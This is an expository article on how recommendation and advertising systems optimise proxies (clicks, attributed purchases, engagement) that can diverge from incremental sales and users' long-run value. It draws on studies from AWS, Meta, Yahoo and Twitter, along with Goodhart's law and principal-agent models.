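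A shop that wants to recommend the bag can set a minimum relevance instead of a weight. If it asks for the most profitable product with a relevance of at least 0.3, the watch is excluded and the bag ranks first because it is more profitable than the card. Alibaba used minimums in this way when it simulated a compromise between its own revenue and its advertisers' results.

If the shop showed the card to half its visitors and the watch to the other half, it would average 0.5 on both measures, compared with 0.4 for the bag. The bag is the better choice only if these averages leave out an important effect, for instance if shoppers who see an irrelevant watch stop looking at recommendations altogether.

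### Amazon's film demonstration

To demonstrate the additional objective, AWS made up a streaming service that wants to spend less on the royalties it pays each time someone watches a film. AWS took the films and reviews from MovieLens, a public dataset, and made up the royalties, which were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 cents for the first five films in the catalogue.

Personalize always favours high values in the chosen column, but this service wanted low royalties, so AWS multiplied each royalty by −1. If royalties range from 0 to 10 cents, a film with no royalty has the highest value, 0, and a film with a 10-cent royalty has the lowest, −0.10. Rescaling turns these values into 1 and 0.

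If someone forgot the minus sign, the free film would get 0 and the 10-cent film 1. Personalize would steer subscribers towards the films that cost the service most, and changing the setting from "low" to "high" would make this worse. Amazon's own performance score might not reveal the mistake, because it uses the same column to measure the value of the recommendations, so higher royalties would look like a success. To find the mistake, the business would have to check the royalties it was paying.

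AWS trained one model with the objective off, one at "low" and one at "high", and compared them:

| Measure | Off | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total royalties on one user's 25 recommended films | $0.59 | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| Catalogue coverage (share of films the system recommends) | 0.188 | 0.171 | 0.130 |
| Amazon's score for the business objective | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.169 |
| Share of the first 5 films that were relevant | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
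| Share of the first 25 films that were relevant | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.024 |

The royalties come from the list of a single user, whom AWS picked at random. For this person, the "low" setting replaced only four of the 25 films. Two of the four cost 10 cents each, and losing them accounts for roughly the whole fall from $0.59 to $0.40. At "high", eight of the original films were gone. *Kazaam*, which was free to show, rose from fourth place to first at both settings. (AWS's commentary credits this rise to *The Big Squeeze*, but its own list shows *Kazaam*.)

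The score for the business objective, measured across many users, was slightly worse at the "low" setting than with the objective off. One person's list may therefore make that setting look better than it is.

AWS's figures give mixed support to its statement that relevance tends to fall as the business objective gains weight. Relevance measures covering the first five films fell at both settings, while those covering the first 10 or 25 rose. The change would look like a loss on a television screen with room for five films, but like a small gain to someone who scrolls through the whole list. AWS trained one model per setting and gives no margins of error, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

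Coverage drops because a system that prefers cheap films has fewer films to choose from, and it recommends titles with high royalties only to the viewers most likely to want them.

AWS tested the models offline on past reviews, so nobody saw the recommendations. The service would pay the full $0.59 or $0.20 only if the user watched all 25 films. If the cheaper list led people to watch less and eventually cancel, the service could lose more money than it saved on royalties. AWS recommends comparing the settings in a live test with customers before choosing one.

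## The difference between the event counted and the outcome wanted

An advertiser who wants sales can usually choose between optimising for clicks and optimising for purchases. The standard advice is to choose purchases, because they are the latest event the platform can count and so the closest to the money. The advice depends on five premises:

- The platform records purchases correctly.
- Purchases are frequent enough for the system to learn from.
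- They happen soon enough after the ad to guide later bids.
- A counted purchase reflects what the sale is worth to the advertiser.
- The ad caused the purchase.

Any of these can fail, but the advice did well in a very large direct test. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram who were optimising for purchases. For a small share of each campaign's traffic, the researchers had the system optimise for clicks instead. In both versions they withheld the ads from a random group of users to estimate how many people bought because of the ad, known as incremental customers. The median cost of an incremental customer was $38.16 when optimising for purchases. The median loss from switching to clicks would raise that cost by 31%, to $49.93. About 90% of the estimated differences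 favoured purchases.

At those prices, $1,000 brings in about 26 incremental customers under the purchase objective and 20 under the click objective, or roughly three quarters as many. Two of the four researchers worked at Meta at the time. Every advertiser in the sample had already chosen the purchase objective, so the study can't show how the switch would affect advertisers who had a good reason to choose clicks.

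### Missing purchases and accidental clicks

A platform can miss a purchase if the buyer pays in a physical shop or has opted out of tracking. If it misses 30% of purchases in every group of people, the groups' ranking by purchase rate stays the same, but the predictions are 30% too low. An advertiser who values a purchase at $50 would have to bid about $71 to make up for it.

If a platform misses a larger share of purchases from one group than from another, as can happen when a tracking pixel fails in one web browser, it can rank the groups' purchase rates in the wrong order. For example, if one group has a purchase rate of 2% and the platform records half of its purchases, while another has a rate of 1.5% and the platform records 90%, the recorded rates are 1% and 1.35%.

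Platform errors can also distort the figures. In November 2020, Facebook disclosed a bug that had given advertisers incorrect conversion figures from its experiments for about a year (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, *Close Enough?*, 2022).

Platforms record clicks directly, but some clicks are accidents. *Unbiased Filtering Of Accidental Clicks in Verizon Media Native Advertising* (2023) describes an 11-day test of a click model that filtered them out. The new model and the old one each served 1% of the company's native ads, which are ads styled like the content around them. Revenue per thousand impressions was 1.18% higher under the new model. That figure measures the platform's income and doesn't show whether advertisers sold more.

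### A rare event or a common one

Suppose a software company can advertise to students or to small firms. It wants paying customers, but registrations are much more common.

| Per 10,000 showings | Students | Small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 200 | 150 |
| Paying customers | 10 | 15 |

By the same two-standard-error rule as in the shop example, the company would need about 5,500 showings to each group to separate their registration rates, and about 40,000 to separate their payment rates. The company would get a confident answer sooner from registrations, but they would wrongly point to students. After 5,500 showings to each group, the count of paying customers is still a better guide than registrations, even though noise gives it nearly a one in four chance of pointing to students too.

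The two events disagree because of the second factor in this product:

P(payment) = P(registration) × P(payment | registration)

Only 5% of the students who register go on to pay, compared with 10% of the firms. If 7% of registrants in both groups paid, students would be the better audience whether the system counted registrations or payments. Counting registrations would show this after the same 5,500 showings, while counting payments would take about 80,000. A common event is therefore a good substitute when the share of people who go on to the wanted outcome is steady across the groups the system chooses between, even if that share is low. A company can check whether the share is steady by comparing how often registrants from different audiences and ads pay in its own records.

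Wernerfelt and colleagues found that advertisers with below-median past spending lost much more from the switch to clicks than larger ones did. One might have expected the opposite, since clicks are more common and small advertisers have fewer purchases to learn from. The reason isn't clear from their data, but the platform's models may also learn from other advertisers' purchases, so that a small shop doesn't depend only on its own.

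### Purchases that arrive late

Suppose a shop's sock ads and sofa ads each eventually lead to 40 purchases per 10,000 clicks. Customers make 36 of the sock purchases on the day they click, but only 10 of the sofa purchases, with the other 30 following over a month. A system that treats every click without a same-day purchase as a failure will estimate the purchase rates at 0.36% for socks and 0.10% for sofas. If the bid per purchase is the same for both, it will bid less than a third as much for a sofa click as for a sock click. Waiting a month before counting would correct the estimates, but the system would then be learning from last month's prices and stock.

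Olivier Chapelle proposed a way round this in *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising* (2014). One model estimates p, the chance that a person will eventually buy, and another estimates λ, the rate at which eventual buyers do so. The probability of seeing no purchase by time t after the click is then

1 − p + p × e^(−λt)

Let p be the probability that a person who clicks eventually buys. Just after the click, the chance of having seen no purchase is close to 1 whatever the value of p, so the absence of a purchase is hardly any evidence that the person will not buy. As time passes, that chance falls towards 1 − p, and the method increasingly treats the click as one that led to no purchase. The method still needs enough completed purchases to estimate the delay. For outcomes that take many months, a platform has to use a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts the later outcome.

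### Purchases of unequal value

A system that counts purchases treats a $20 order and a $200 order alike. The usual remedy is to weight each conversion by its value. Pathak, Shiraki and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Click Destinations*, describe a measure of this kind at Meta, which they call Advertiser Value:

AV = Σ v(i) × [1 if click i leads to a conversion, otherwise 0]

where v(i) is the value of the conversion to the advertiser. They used it to decide whether a click on an ad should open the advertiser's website or its app. Each of their tests ran for three weeks and compared groups that each made up 10% of the platform's users. Sending every eligible click to the app lowered total value by 1.05%. Among ads optimised for purchases and other late events, the same policy raised value by 0.1%. A platform that looked only at the total would have rejected the app for the ads where it helped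 slightly.

The formula is only as good as the values in it, which can be amounts that advertisers report, estimates from a model or some other proxy. Revenue can also mislead, because it ignores costs. According to AdExchanger's *Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data*, Meta can optimise for profit margin if the advertiser supplies the margin on each item, so a $20 product can outrank a $30 one that earns less profit. Advertisers can also optimise for narrower events, such as a customer's first purchase.

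Weighting by value also makes the data noisier. Suppose a shop receives 99 orders of $20 and one of $2,000. The single large order accounts for half of its revenue, and whichever ad happened to precede it will look excellent. For a sum of this kind, the effective number of equal-sized orders is

(Σv)² / Σv² = 3,980² / 4,039,600 ≈ 3.9

The shop learns about as much about revenue from its hundred orders as it would from four orders of equal size. Capping the largest values would reduce the noise but undervalue customers who place large orders.

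### Purchases that would have happened anyway

Attribution is the rule that credits a conversion to an ad. The common last-click rule credits the last ad the person clicked, provided the click fell within a set window, such as seven days. Other rules also credit ads that people saw without clicking. PPC Land's *ChatGPT Ads gains view-through conversions with a fixed 1-day window* (2026) reports that OpenAI had started showing advertisers a count, separate from the main total, of conversions that came within a day of someone seeing an ad.

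An ad's incremental effect is the number of conversions with the ad minus the number there would have been without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so attribution rules use timing as a substitute for evidence that the ad caused the conversion.

Suppose an advertiser can spend $500 to show an ad to either 1,000 people in group X or 1,000 people in group Y. In group X, 10% of people buy whether or not they see the ad. In group Y, 1% buy without seeing it and 3% buy after seeing it. The platform credits the ad with every purchase by someone who saw it.

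| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases without the ad | 100 | 10 |
| Purchases with the ad | 100 | 30 |
| Attributed purchases | 100 | 30 |
| Incremental purchases | 0 | 20 |
| Cost per attributed purchase | $5.00 | $16.67 |
| Cost per incremental purchase | No purchases gained | $25.00 |

Suppose an advertising system can show an ad to group X, who would buy the product anyway, or to group Y, some of whom would buy it only if they saw the ad. A system that maximises attributed purchases, meaning those credited to the ad, chooses X. Group X might be people who already have the product in their basket, and a good purchase-prediction model is built to find them. The advertiser's results page shows 100 sales at $5 each, but the business sells exactly what it would have sold without advertising. A system that maximises incremental purchases, meaning those the ad caused, chooses Y.

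Attribution can also give an ad too little credit. If half of the 20 extra buyers in group Y bought after the window closed, the platform would not count ten sales that the ad caused.

In this example, optimising for the latest event can be worse than optimising for an earlier one. If 2% of group X and 5% of group Y click on the ad, optimising for clicks favours Y. The results from Meta suggest that such cases are in the minority, since optimising for purchases usually produced more incremental customers as well.

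### Estimating the effect without an experiment

The surest way to measure an ad's incremental effect is a randomised trial, in which the platform withholds the ad from people chosen at random. Trials cost money and some advertisers don't want to miss part of their audience, so analysts often compare people who saw an ad with similar people who didn't.

Gordon and colleagues tested how well this works on 663 randomised trials that advertisers had started on Facebook in the United States between November 2019 and March 2020. Each trial had at least a million people in the group that could see the ads, and together the trials measured 1,673 outcomes. The researchers calculated the true effect of each campaign from its trial. They then set aside the control group, as if the advertiser had never run a trial, and tried to estimate the same effect by comparing people who had seen the ad with people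 who hadn't.

They used two methods and more than 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's prediction of whether the user would convert. Propensity matching estimates each person's chance of seeing the ad and compares people with similar chances. Double machine learning also predicts the outcome and combines the two predictions to reduce the bias in each. The table shows the median lift, which is the number of extra conversions as a percentage of those expected without the ad.

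| Outcome | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Propensity matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (such as viewing a page) | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle (such as adding to a cart) | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late (such as a purchase) | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning was the better method overall, but its median error was 57 percentage points for late outcomes and more than 100 for the others. A campaign that had raised purchases by 5% could easily appear to have raised them by 50%. People who spend more time on Facebook see more ads and also tend to do more online, including shopping, and the user data wasn't enough to fully separate the effect of the ads from this difference in activity. The researchers think a platform would need to store the details of every auction to get more accurate estimates.

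Late events, such as purchases, are harder to study than early ones, such as page views, even with a randomised trial. The trials detected a statistically significant effect for 76% of early outcomes and 60% of late ones, mainly because ads change purchases less than they change page views.

The trials date from before Apple's 2021 restrictions on tracking, and platforms' methods have changed since. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) proposed using past trials to predict the effect of campaigns that had none. In the April 2026 version, a model trained on 2,226 Meta trials explained 88% of the variation in incremental conversions per dollar across campaigns it hadn't seen, while last-click attribution explained 19%. The gap was smaller when the task was only to decide whether a campaign had passed a set threshold.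 Last-click counts led to a different decision from the trial in 12–20% of campaigns, and the model in 8–12%.

Last-click conversions were among the model's inputs. A count that measures the effect badly can still help to predict it, once trials have shown how the two are related. But the method needs many trials. The model explained 37% of the variation with 50 trials and 72% with 400, so the method suits a platform much better than a single advertiser.

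### Bidding on incremental effect

A bidding system can also aim at the incremental effect directly. Xu, Shao and colleagues (2015), in *Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection*, proposed replacing the predicted chance of a purchase in the bid with the increase in that chance:

standard bid ∝ P(purchase | ad)

lift-based bid ∝ P(purchase | ad) − P(purchase | no ad)

Under the standard rule, an advertiser that pays $50 per purchase would bid $5.00 per impression for group X and $1.50 for group Y. If it paid $50 per incremental purchase instead, it would bid nothing for X and $1.00 for Y.

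The lift is smaller than the purchase rate, so a lift-based bidder that kept the same price would lose most of its auctions to standard bidders. Xu and colleagues therefore multiply the price by the ratio of the average purchase rate to the average lift. If the average purchase rate is 2% and the average lift is 0.5%, a bid of $100 per purchase becomes $400 per incremental purchase.

They tested the idea at Yahoo, where most of them worked, for five advertisers. They split users at random into three equal groups. One group saw no ads from the campaign, one saw ads bought by standard bidding and one saw ads bought by lift-based bidding. Both bidders had the same budget and received credit for the same number of actions, such as purchases. Each bidder's incremental actions are those its group took beyond the number taken by the group that saw no ads.

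| Advertiser | Attributed actions under either method | Incremental, standard bidding | Incremental, lift-based bidding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 72 | 184 |
| 2 | 80 | 73 | 157 |
| 3 | 240 | 39 | 71 |
| 4 | 200 | 124 | 579 |
| 5 | 500 | 1,098 | 2,681 |

The attributed count doesn't distinguish the two methods, although one produced about two to five times as many extra actions as the other. It was also too low for some advertisers and too high for others. The evidence is strong for advertisers 4 and 5 but weak for advertiser 3, where the two bidders' totals were 1,477 and 1,509, a gap that chance could easily produce.

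Lift-based bidding was worse for the company doing the bidding. Advertisers paid the company for each attributed action, and it bought the ad space itself. To get the same number of attributed actions, the lift-based bidder spent 1% to 38% more on ad space. Xu and colleagues conclude that a bidder will adopt the method only if the advertiser pays for the share of each purchase that the ad caused. For group Y, that share is 2% out of 3%, or two thirds. A standard bidder that expects two thirds of the credit lowers its bid from $1.50 to $1.00, the same as the lift-based bid. For group X, it expects no credit and bids nothing.

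Later work dealt with practical obstacles. Past data come mostly from advertising to likely buyers, which biases lift predictions trained on those data. *Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* (2020) reports a field test in which lift-based bidding brought 0.9% more visitors to physical stores than standard bidding and paid 24–30% as much per impression and per conversion. People less likely to buy were cheaper to reach because most rival bidders were competing for likely buyers. *A Real-World Implementation of Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* (2022) combined predictions of lift and clicks so that the method would work under existing billing rules.

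Xu and colleagues predict the two purchase rates and subtract one from the other. Pathak and colleagues' work on website and app destinations suggests that predicting the difference directly can work better. They first predicted the chance of a conversion for each destination and chose by comparing the two, which raised Advertiser Value by 0.42% over always opening the website. A model trained to predict which destination was better raised it by 0.54%. The first model had mostly learned what makes people likely to convert at all, which helps little in choosing between two destinations for the same person.

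### What platforms have offered since 2025

In spring 2025 Meta rolled out an option called incremental attribution (Loomer, 2025, *Incremental Attribution Explained*). If an advertiser chooses it over standard attribution, Meta's models predict which conversions the ads caused, and the system optimises for those. In January 2026 Meta told investors that the latest version produced 24% more incremental conversions than the standard setting, and that the product had reached annualised revenue of several billion dollars within seven months of launch. The 24% is an average that Meta reported for its own product. An advertiser who switches may see the total of attributed conversions fall, as it would from 100 to 30 on moving from group X to group Y.

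Google's recent additions mostly concern measurement. *Strengthen media measurement and ROI clarity with incrementality testing improvements* (Google, November 2025) announced that a trial that might once have cost more than $100,000 could now cost $5,000. In September 2026, Google made generally available a tool that compares regions with and without a campaign (Malhotra, 2026, *Drive profitable growth with new data and measurement tools*). For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Set up Measurement Partner Integrations* mentions that some outside partners may measure incremental effects.

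A $5,000 trial can be too small to give a clear result. At the median cost per extra customer on Meta, that money brings in about 130 extra customers. If that is a 5% lift, the advertiser is comparing roughly 2,750 purchases with 2,620 in a control group of the same size, a difference of a little under two standard errors.

Measuring the effect also doesn't change which people the system favours. Suppose an advertiser runs a trial across groups X and Y together and finds that 20 of 130 attributed purchases were incremental, or about 15%. It could sensibly cut its bid from $50 to $7.69 per attributed purchase. The system would then value an impression at 77 cents in group X and 23 cents in group Y, so it would still favour X. The advertiser would waste less money, but to reach the right people it would have to run separate campaigns for the two groups or use a system that bids on the incremental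 effect.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control.

In advertising, a proxy can become a worse measure of the outcome because people respond to the target. An agency that earns a bonus for cheap clicks, for example, can write misleading ads. A proxy can also get worse when nobody changes their behaviour. Purchases might be a fair sign of an ad's effect if the platform showed the ad to people at random. Once the system targets likely buyers, it reaches more people who would have bought anyway, and purchases become a worse sign of the ad's effect. A proxy's record from before a system optimised for it is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform as an objective.

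A proxy can still be useful under this law. Optimising for clicks on Meta brought in about three quarters as many incremental customers per dollar as optimising for purchases. The law also applies to purchases, which are a proxy too, so it isn't a reason to prefer late events over early ones. Advertisers can't use it to estimate how much a measure will deteriorate. They have to find that out by running a trial while the system is optimising for that measure.

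### The multitask model

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a related problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). An employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one. A school, for example, may be able to measure how much teachers raise test scores but not how much they encourage curiosity. If effort on one task makes effort on the other harder, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one.

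In a simple version with quadratic costs and no risk, the best bonus per unit of measured work is

bonus = B₁ − c × B₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a unit of measured and unmeasured work, and c is how strongly the tasks compete for effort. If both are worth $1 and c is 0.5, the best bonus is 50 cents. At $1, the loss on the unmeasured task cancels the whole gain, and the two sides together do no better than with a flat wage. If c is zero, the full $1 is right.

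The model fits the bidding companies in the Yahoo test fairly well. They were measured on winning attributed actions but not on persuading people who wouldn't otherwise have acted, and money spent on one task was not available for the other. Paying them more per attributed action would give them more reason to pursue group X. Xu and colleagues proposed changing what the advertiser pays for.

Holmström and Milgrom's argument for a flat wage fits the bidding software less well, because it assumes that a worker will do some of both tasks without a bonus. The software has no such inclination, and lowering its bid per purchase leaves X ahead of Y. An advertiser who cares about an uncounted outcome has to add it to the objective, for instance as a profit margin on each sale, or limit the system with a separate rule.

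## When present engagement misleads about long-run value

An advertiser can run a trial to find out how many sales an ad caused. Nobody has an equally good test of whether an hour of scrolling benefited someone, so social feeds and video services rank largely by engagement, which they can count.

### Value to the person and value to the business

Long-run value is the benefit a person or business gets over months or years. For an end user, it includes what they endorse on reflection. If someone enjoys an evening of videos but later wishes they had gone to bed, the evening was worth less to them than you would guess from the hours they watched. For a business, long-run value is mostly profit, and the profit of a service that sells advertising depends on people coming back.

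Value to the user and value to the service can diverge in either direction. Someone who learns to cook from a month of videos and then leaves has gained a lot, but the video service has earned only a month of advertising revenue from them. It earns much more from someone who watches for two hours every night for years and regrets most of it.

A company that maximises this month's engagement can also damage its own later business. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collected examples after a workshop that included staff from seven platforms. In one, Facebook removed some quality measures from its ranking for a random group of users. Removing the measures against clickbait and ad-filled pages mattered most. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than other people, but after two years they were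 less active overall. In another test, YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group.

Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before launching it. A test that short would probably have favoured the wrong option in both cases.

These results concern retention, meaning whether people keep using a service. Retention is closer to long-run value for the business than for the user, since people can keep returning to something they regret.

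### The argument from revealed preference

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach known as revealed preference. Applying this to a feed means assuming that people engage with items because they want them, that they engage more with items they value more, and that a platform can tell from their behaviour which items those are. If all three assumptions are true, ranking by predicted engagement gives people the feed they would value most.

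People use engagement-ranked feeds more. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months. On Twitter, people in a long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. But these figures don't show whether people were glad to use the ranked feeds more, which is the point in dispute.

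### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, question whether people engage only with what they want. In their example, a guest at a party eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could reasonably conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. Like the host, the platform in their model wants to make people happy, but it can see only how long they stay.

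In the model, a person looks at items one after another. Their reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Their impulsive self doesn't weigh anything up. With probability p, an item draws it straight on to the next one, whether or not the reflective self has finished. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. Each item also takes time that the person could have spent on something else, which is worth W. On average:

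items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the person wanted and the second covers those they viewed after they had seen enough. The unwanted items add to engagement but subtract from the benefit.

If v = 2 and W = 1, each wanted item brings a net gain of 1 and each unwanted item a loss of 1.

| Feed | p | q | Items viewed | Net benefit |
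|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Less moreish | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 6 |
| More moreish | 0.83 | 0.80 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

The less moreish feed is better than the original, but people spend a third less time on it. The feed that stays interesting for longer is also better, and people spend over 50% more time on it. A platform that maximised time spent would adopt only the second improvement. It would also prefer the more moreish feed to the original, although that feed destroys nearly all the benefit.

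If moreishness rose further, to 0.85, the net benefit would be negative and the person would quit, because the reflective self decides whether to visit. The platform would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero. When moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, the setting that maximises time spent leaves the person with no net benefit.

Time spent can mislead even if nobody acts on impulse. Someone fixing a tap might watch ten rambling videos, each worth 1.2 to them and taking up time worth 1, for a net benefit of 2. Two clear videos of the same length, worth 3 each, would give them a net benefit of 4 in a fifth of the time.

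The model shows that these things can happen, but not how often they do. It assumes that people can accurately predict how much they will get from a visit, and it leaves out how habits build up over time. It does suggest the practical check of asking people how much they had wanted to see. With the original feed, they would say five items on average, but they viewed nine. The four extra items imply a moreishness of 0.8, which the platform could not work out from the average session length.

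### Popular items and rare favourites

Engagement can mislead even when people always choose what is best for them. A click records that someone picked an item, but not how much they benefited from it. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) studies what happens when a few people would love something that most people would dislike.

In their model, a platform shows two items at each visit, and the person picks one or neither. A popular item is worth 1 to everyone. A niche item is worth a great deal to a few fans and −1 to everyone else, and its average value is zero. If one person in 1,000 is a fan, for example, the item is worth 999 to that person. The items' appeal also varies somewhat at random, so people don't make the same choice every time.

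If the platform shows two popular items to 1,000 people, about 845 of them pick something. If it replaces one with a niche item, only about 756 do. A fan of the niche item is now almost certain to pick something, but their chance was already 84% with the two popular items. That chance can't exceed 100%, however much the fan loves the item, so their enjoyment adds little to the count. Ranking by engagement therefore fills both places with popular items, and the platform never finds out who the fans are.

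Besbes and colleagues propose showing each person one popular item and one niche item at first. If the person picks the niche item, the platform keeps offering both types; otherwise it switches to popular items for good. Most people who aren't fans of the niche type reveal this at the first visit, so the platform gives up about a tenth of a pick per person, once, while fans benefit at every later visit.

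How much this matters to the platform depends on how much it values future visits, which the model represents with a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, each visit counts for 90% as much as the one before. The table compares the proposed method with always showing popular items, in the limit where fans are extremely rare.

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in value to users |
|---|---|---|
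| 0 (only the present visit counts) | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient platform can thus come very close to the highest possible engagement while giving users over 50% more value. It only has to test a wider range of items early on, and doesn't have to measure that value.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumption that the fewer fans a niche item has, the more each fan gets from it. Most of the 54% comes from a tiny number of people who each gain an enormous amount. The conflict also disappears if fans are common enough. With one fan in 100 people and a discount factor of 0.99, testing would gain about 0.16 picks per person and lose 0.1, so a platform that cared only about engagement would also test.

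Besbes and colleagues also simulated a version in which the platform doesn't know the values in advance and the fans' enthusiasm varies. When few people liked the niche type, a mixed start still brought a large gain in value for a small loss of engagement. They leave the case of many niche types to later work. That case could be harder, because a music service with thousands of genres can't try each one on every listener.

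### Inferring value from several behaviours

Designers usually use their own judgement to decide how much each behaviour counts in a ranking score. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) borrow a method from measurement theory, which social scientists use to study things they can't observe directly, such as quality of life. They treat value as a hidden yes-or-no variable and estimate the probability of a yes from everything a user did.

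The method needs an anchor, a behaviour whose relation to value the designer is willing to assume. For notifications on Twitter, the researchers chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

A simplified calculation with invented rates shows how an anchor helps. Suppose people press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value. If they press it on 0.7% of the notifications they click, then 0.7/2 = 35% of those had no value to them. If they press it on 0.14% of the notifications they reply to, that share is only 7%, so a reply is much stronger evidence of value than a click.

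The full model also has to allow for the order in which people do things. Users were more likely to press "See less often" after opening a notification, probably because they needed to read it first. When the researchers left this link out, the model treated a click as evidence against value. With the link included, and a starting probability of 50%, three days of data from millions of users gave these results:

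| Behaviour | Estimated probability that the person valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Clicked the notification | 65% |
| Watched a video | 77% |
| Stayed more than 6 seconds | 80% |
| Replied | 93% |
| Stayed more than 12 seconds | 95% |

The model can also capture combinations that a weighted sum would miss. A long stay in the app gave a probability of 91% when it followed opening a notification from the phone's home screen, but only 64% when it followed a click inside the app, since that person was already using Twitter and might have stayed anyway.

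The researchers, who all worked for Twitter as staff, intern or paid consultant, judged the model mainly by whether its results looked sensible. They recommend comparing its estimates with survey answers and watching whether users complain or leave, but don't report doing either. The anchor can also miss compulsive use, because someone hooked on a feed may never press "See less often". Likes would be no safer as an anchor, because people also use them to bookmark a post or end a conversation.

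### An audit of Twitter's ranking

If engagement reveals what people want, people should say they want the posts that an engagement-based ranking picks for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

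The table gives the difference between the ranked tweets and the chronological ones in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores usually vary.

| Measure | Ranked compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
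| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Participants liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall, but they liked the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time with the ranked feed. For political tweets at least, people's behaviour favoured the ranked feed, while their stated preferences favoured the chronological one.

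The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the roughly 20 tweets that person had rated. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person didn't want more, and used the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the one Twitter's ranking produced.

Almost all of the fall in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by stated preference could therefore make people's feeds calmer but show them fewer opposing views. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, instead of at random, they reduced the hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

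The stated-preference feed could draw on only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A platform could choose from many more, including civil posts by political opponents. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Because the audit captured one moment, it can't show how writers would change their tweets if the ranking changed.

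In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) later compared posts on the same platform, by then called X, with users' broader values. In autumn 2024, they asked 715 US users how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition and caring for others. They then compared each person's ordering with the values in their feed, using a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, at 0.30, while the values that X's ranking promoted were slightly opposed to theirs, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

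Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well, but replies barely matched them for Republicans and slightly conflicted with them for Democrats. People may reply to argue, and X then learns to show them more posts to argue with. Epstein and colleagues consider this explanation consistent with their data but untested. They had only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

In the notification study, a reply had counted as strong evidence of value. Both results may be right, because someone who enjoys arguing has no reason to press "See less often". A designer still has to decide whether an enjoyable argument is valuable.

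### What people say they want

Stated preferences also have faults. People may give the answer that sounds best or not know what they will enjoy, and small changes in wording can change their answers. Participants in the 2023 industry workshop had often seen different answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" They also found it hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 on five-point scales. According to former employees, Facebook chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. A company can therefore pick the question that supports what it already wants to do.

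<br>

Survey answers are also scarce, because a platform can ask about only a tiny fraction of posts and must predict the answers for the rest. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation in actual answers. As with rare purchases, this noise can outweigh the advantage of using a measure closer to what matters.

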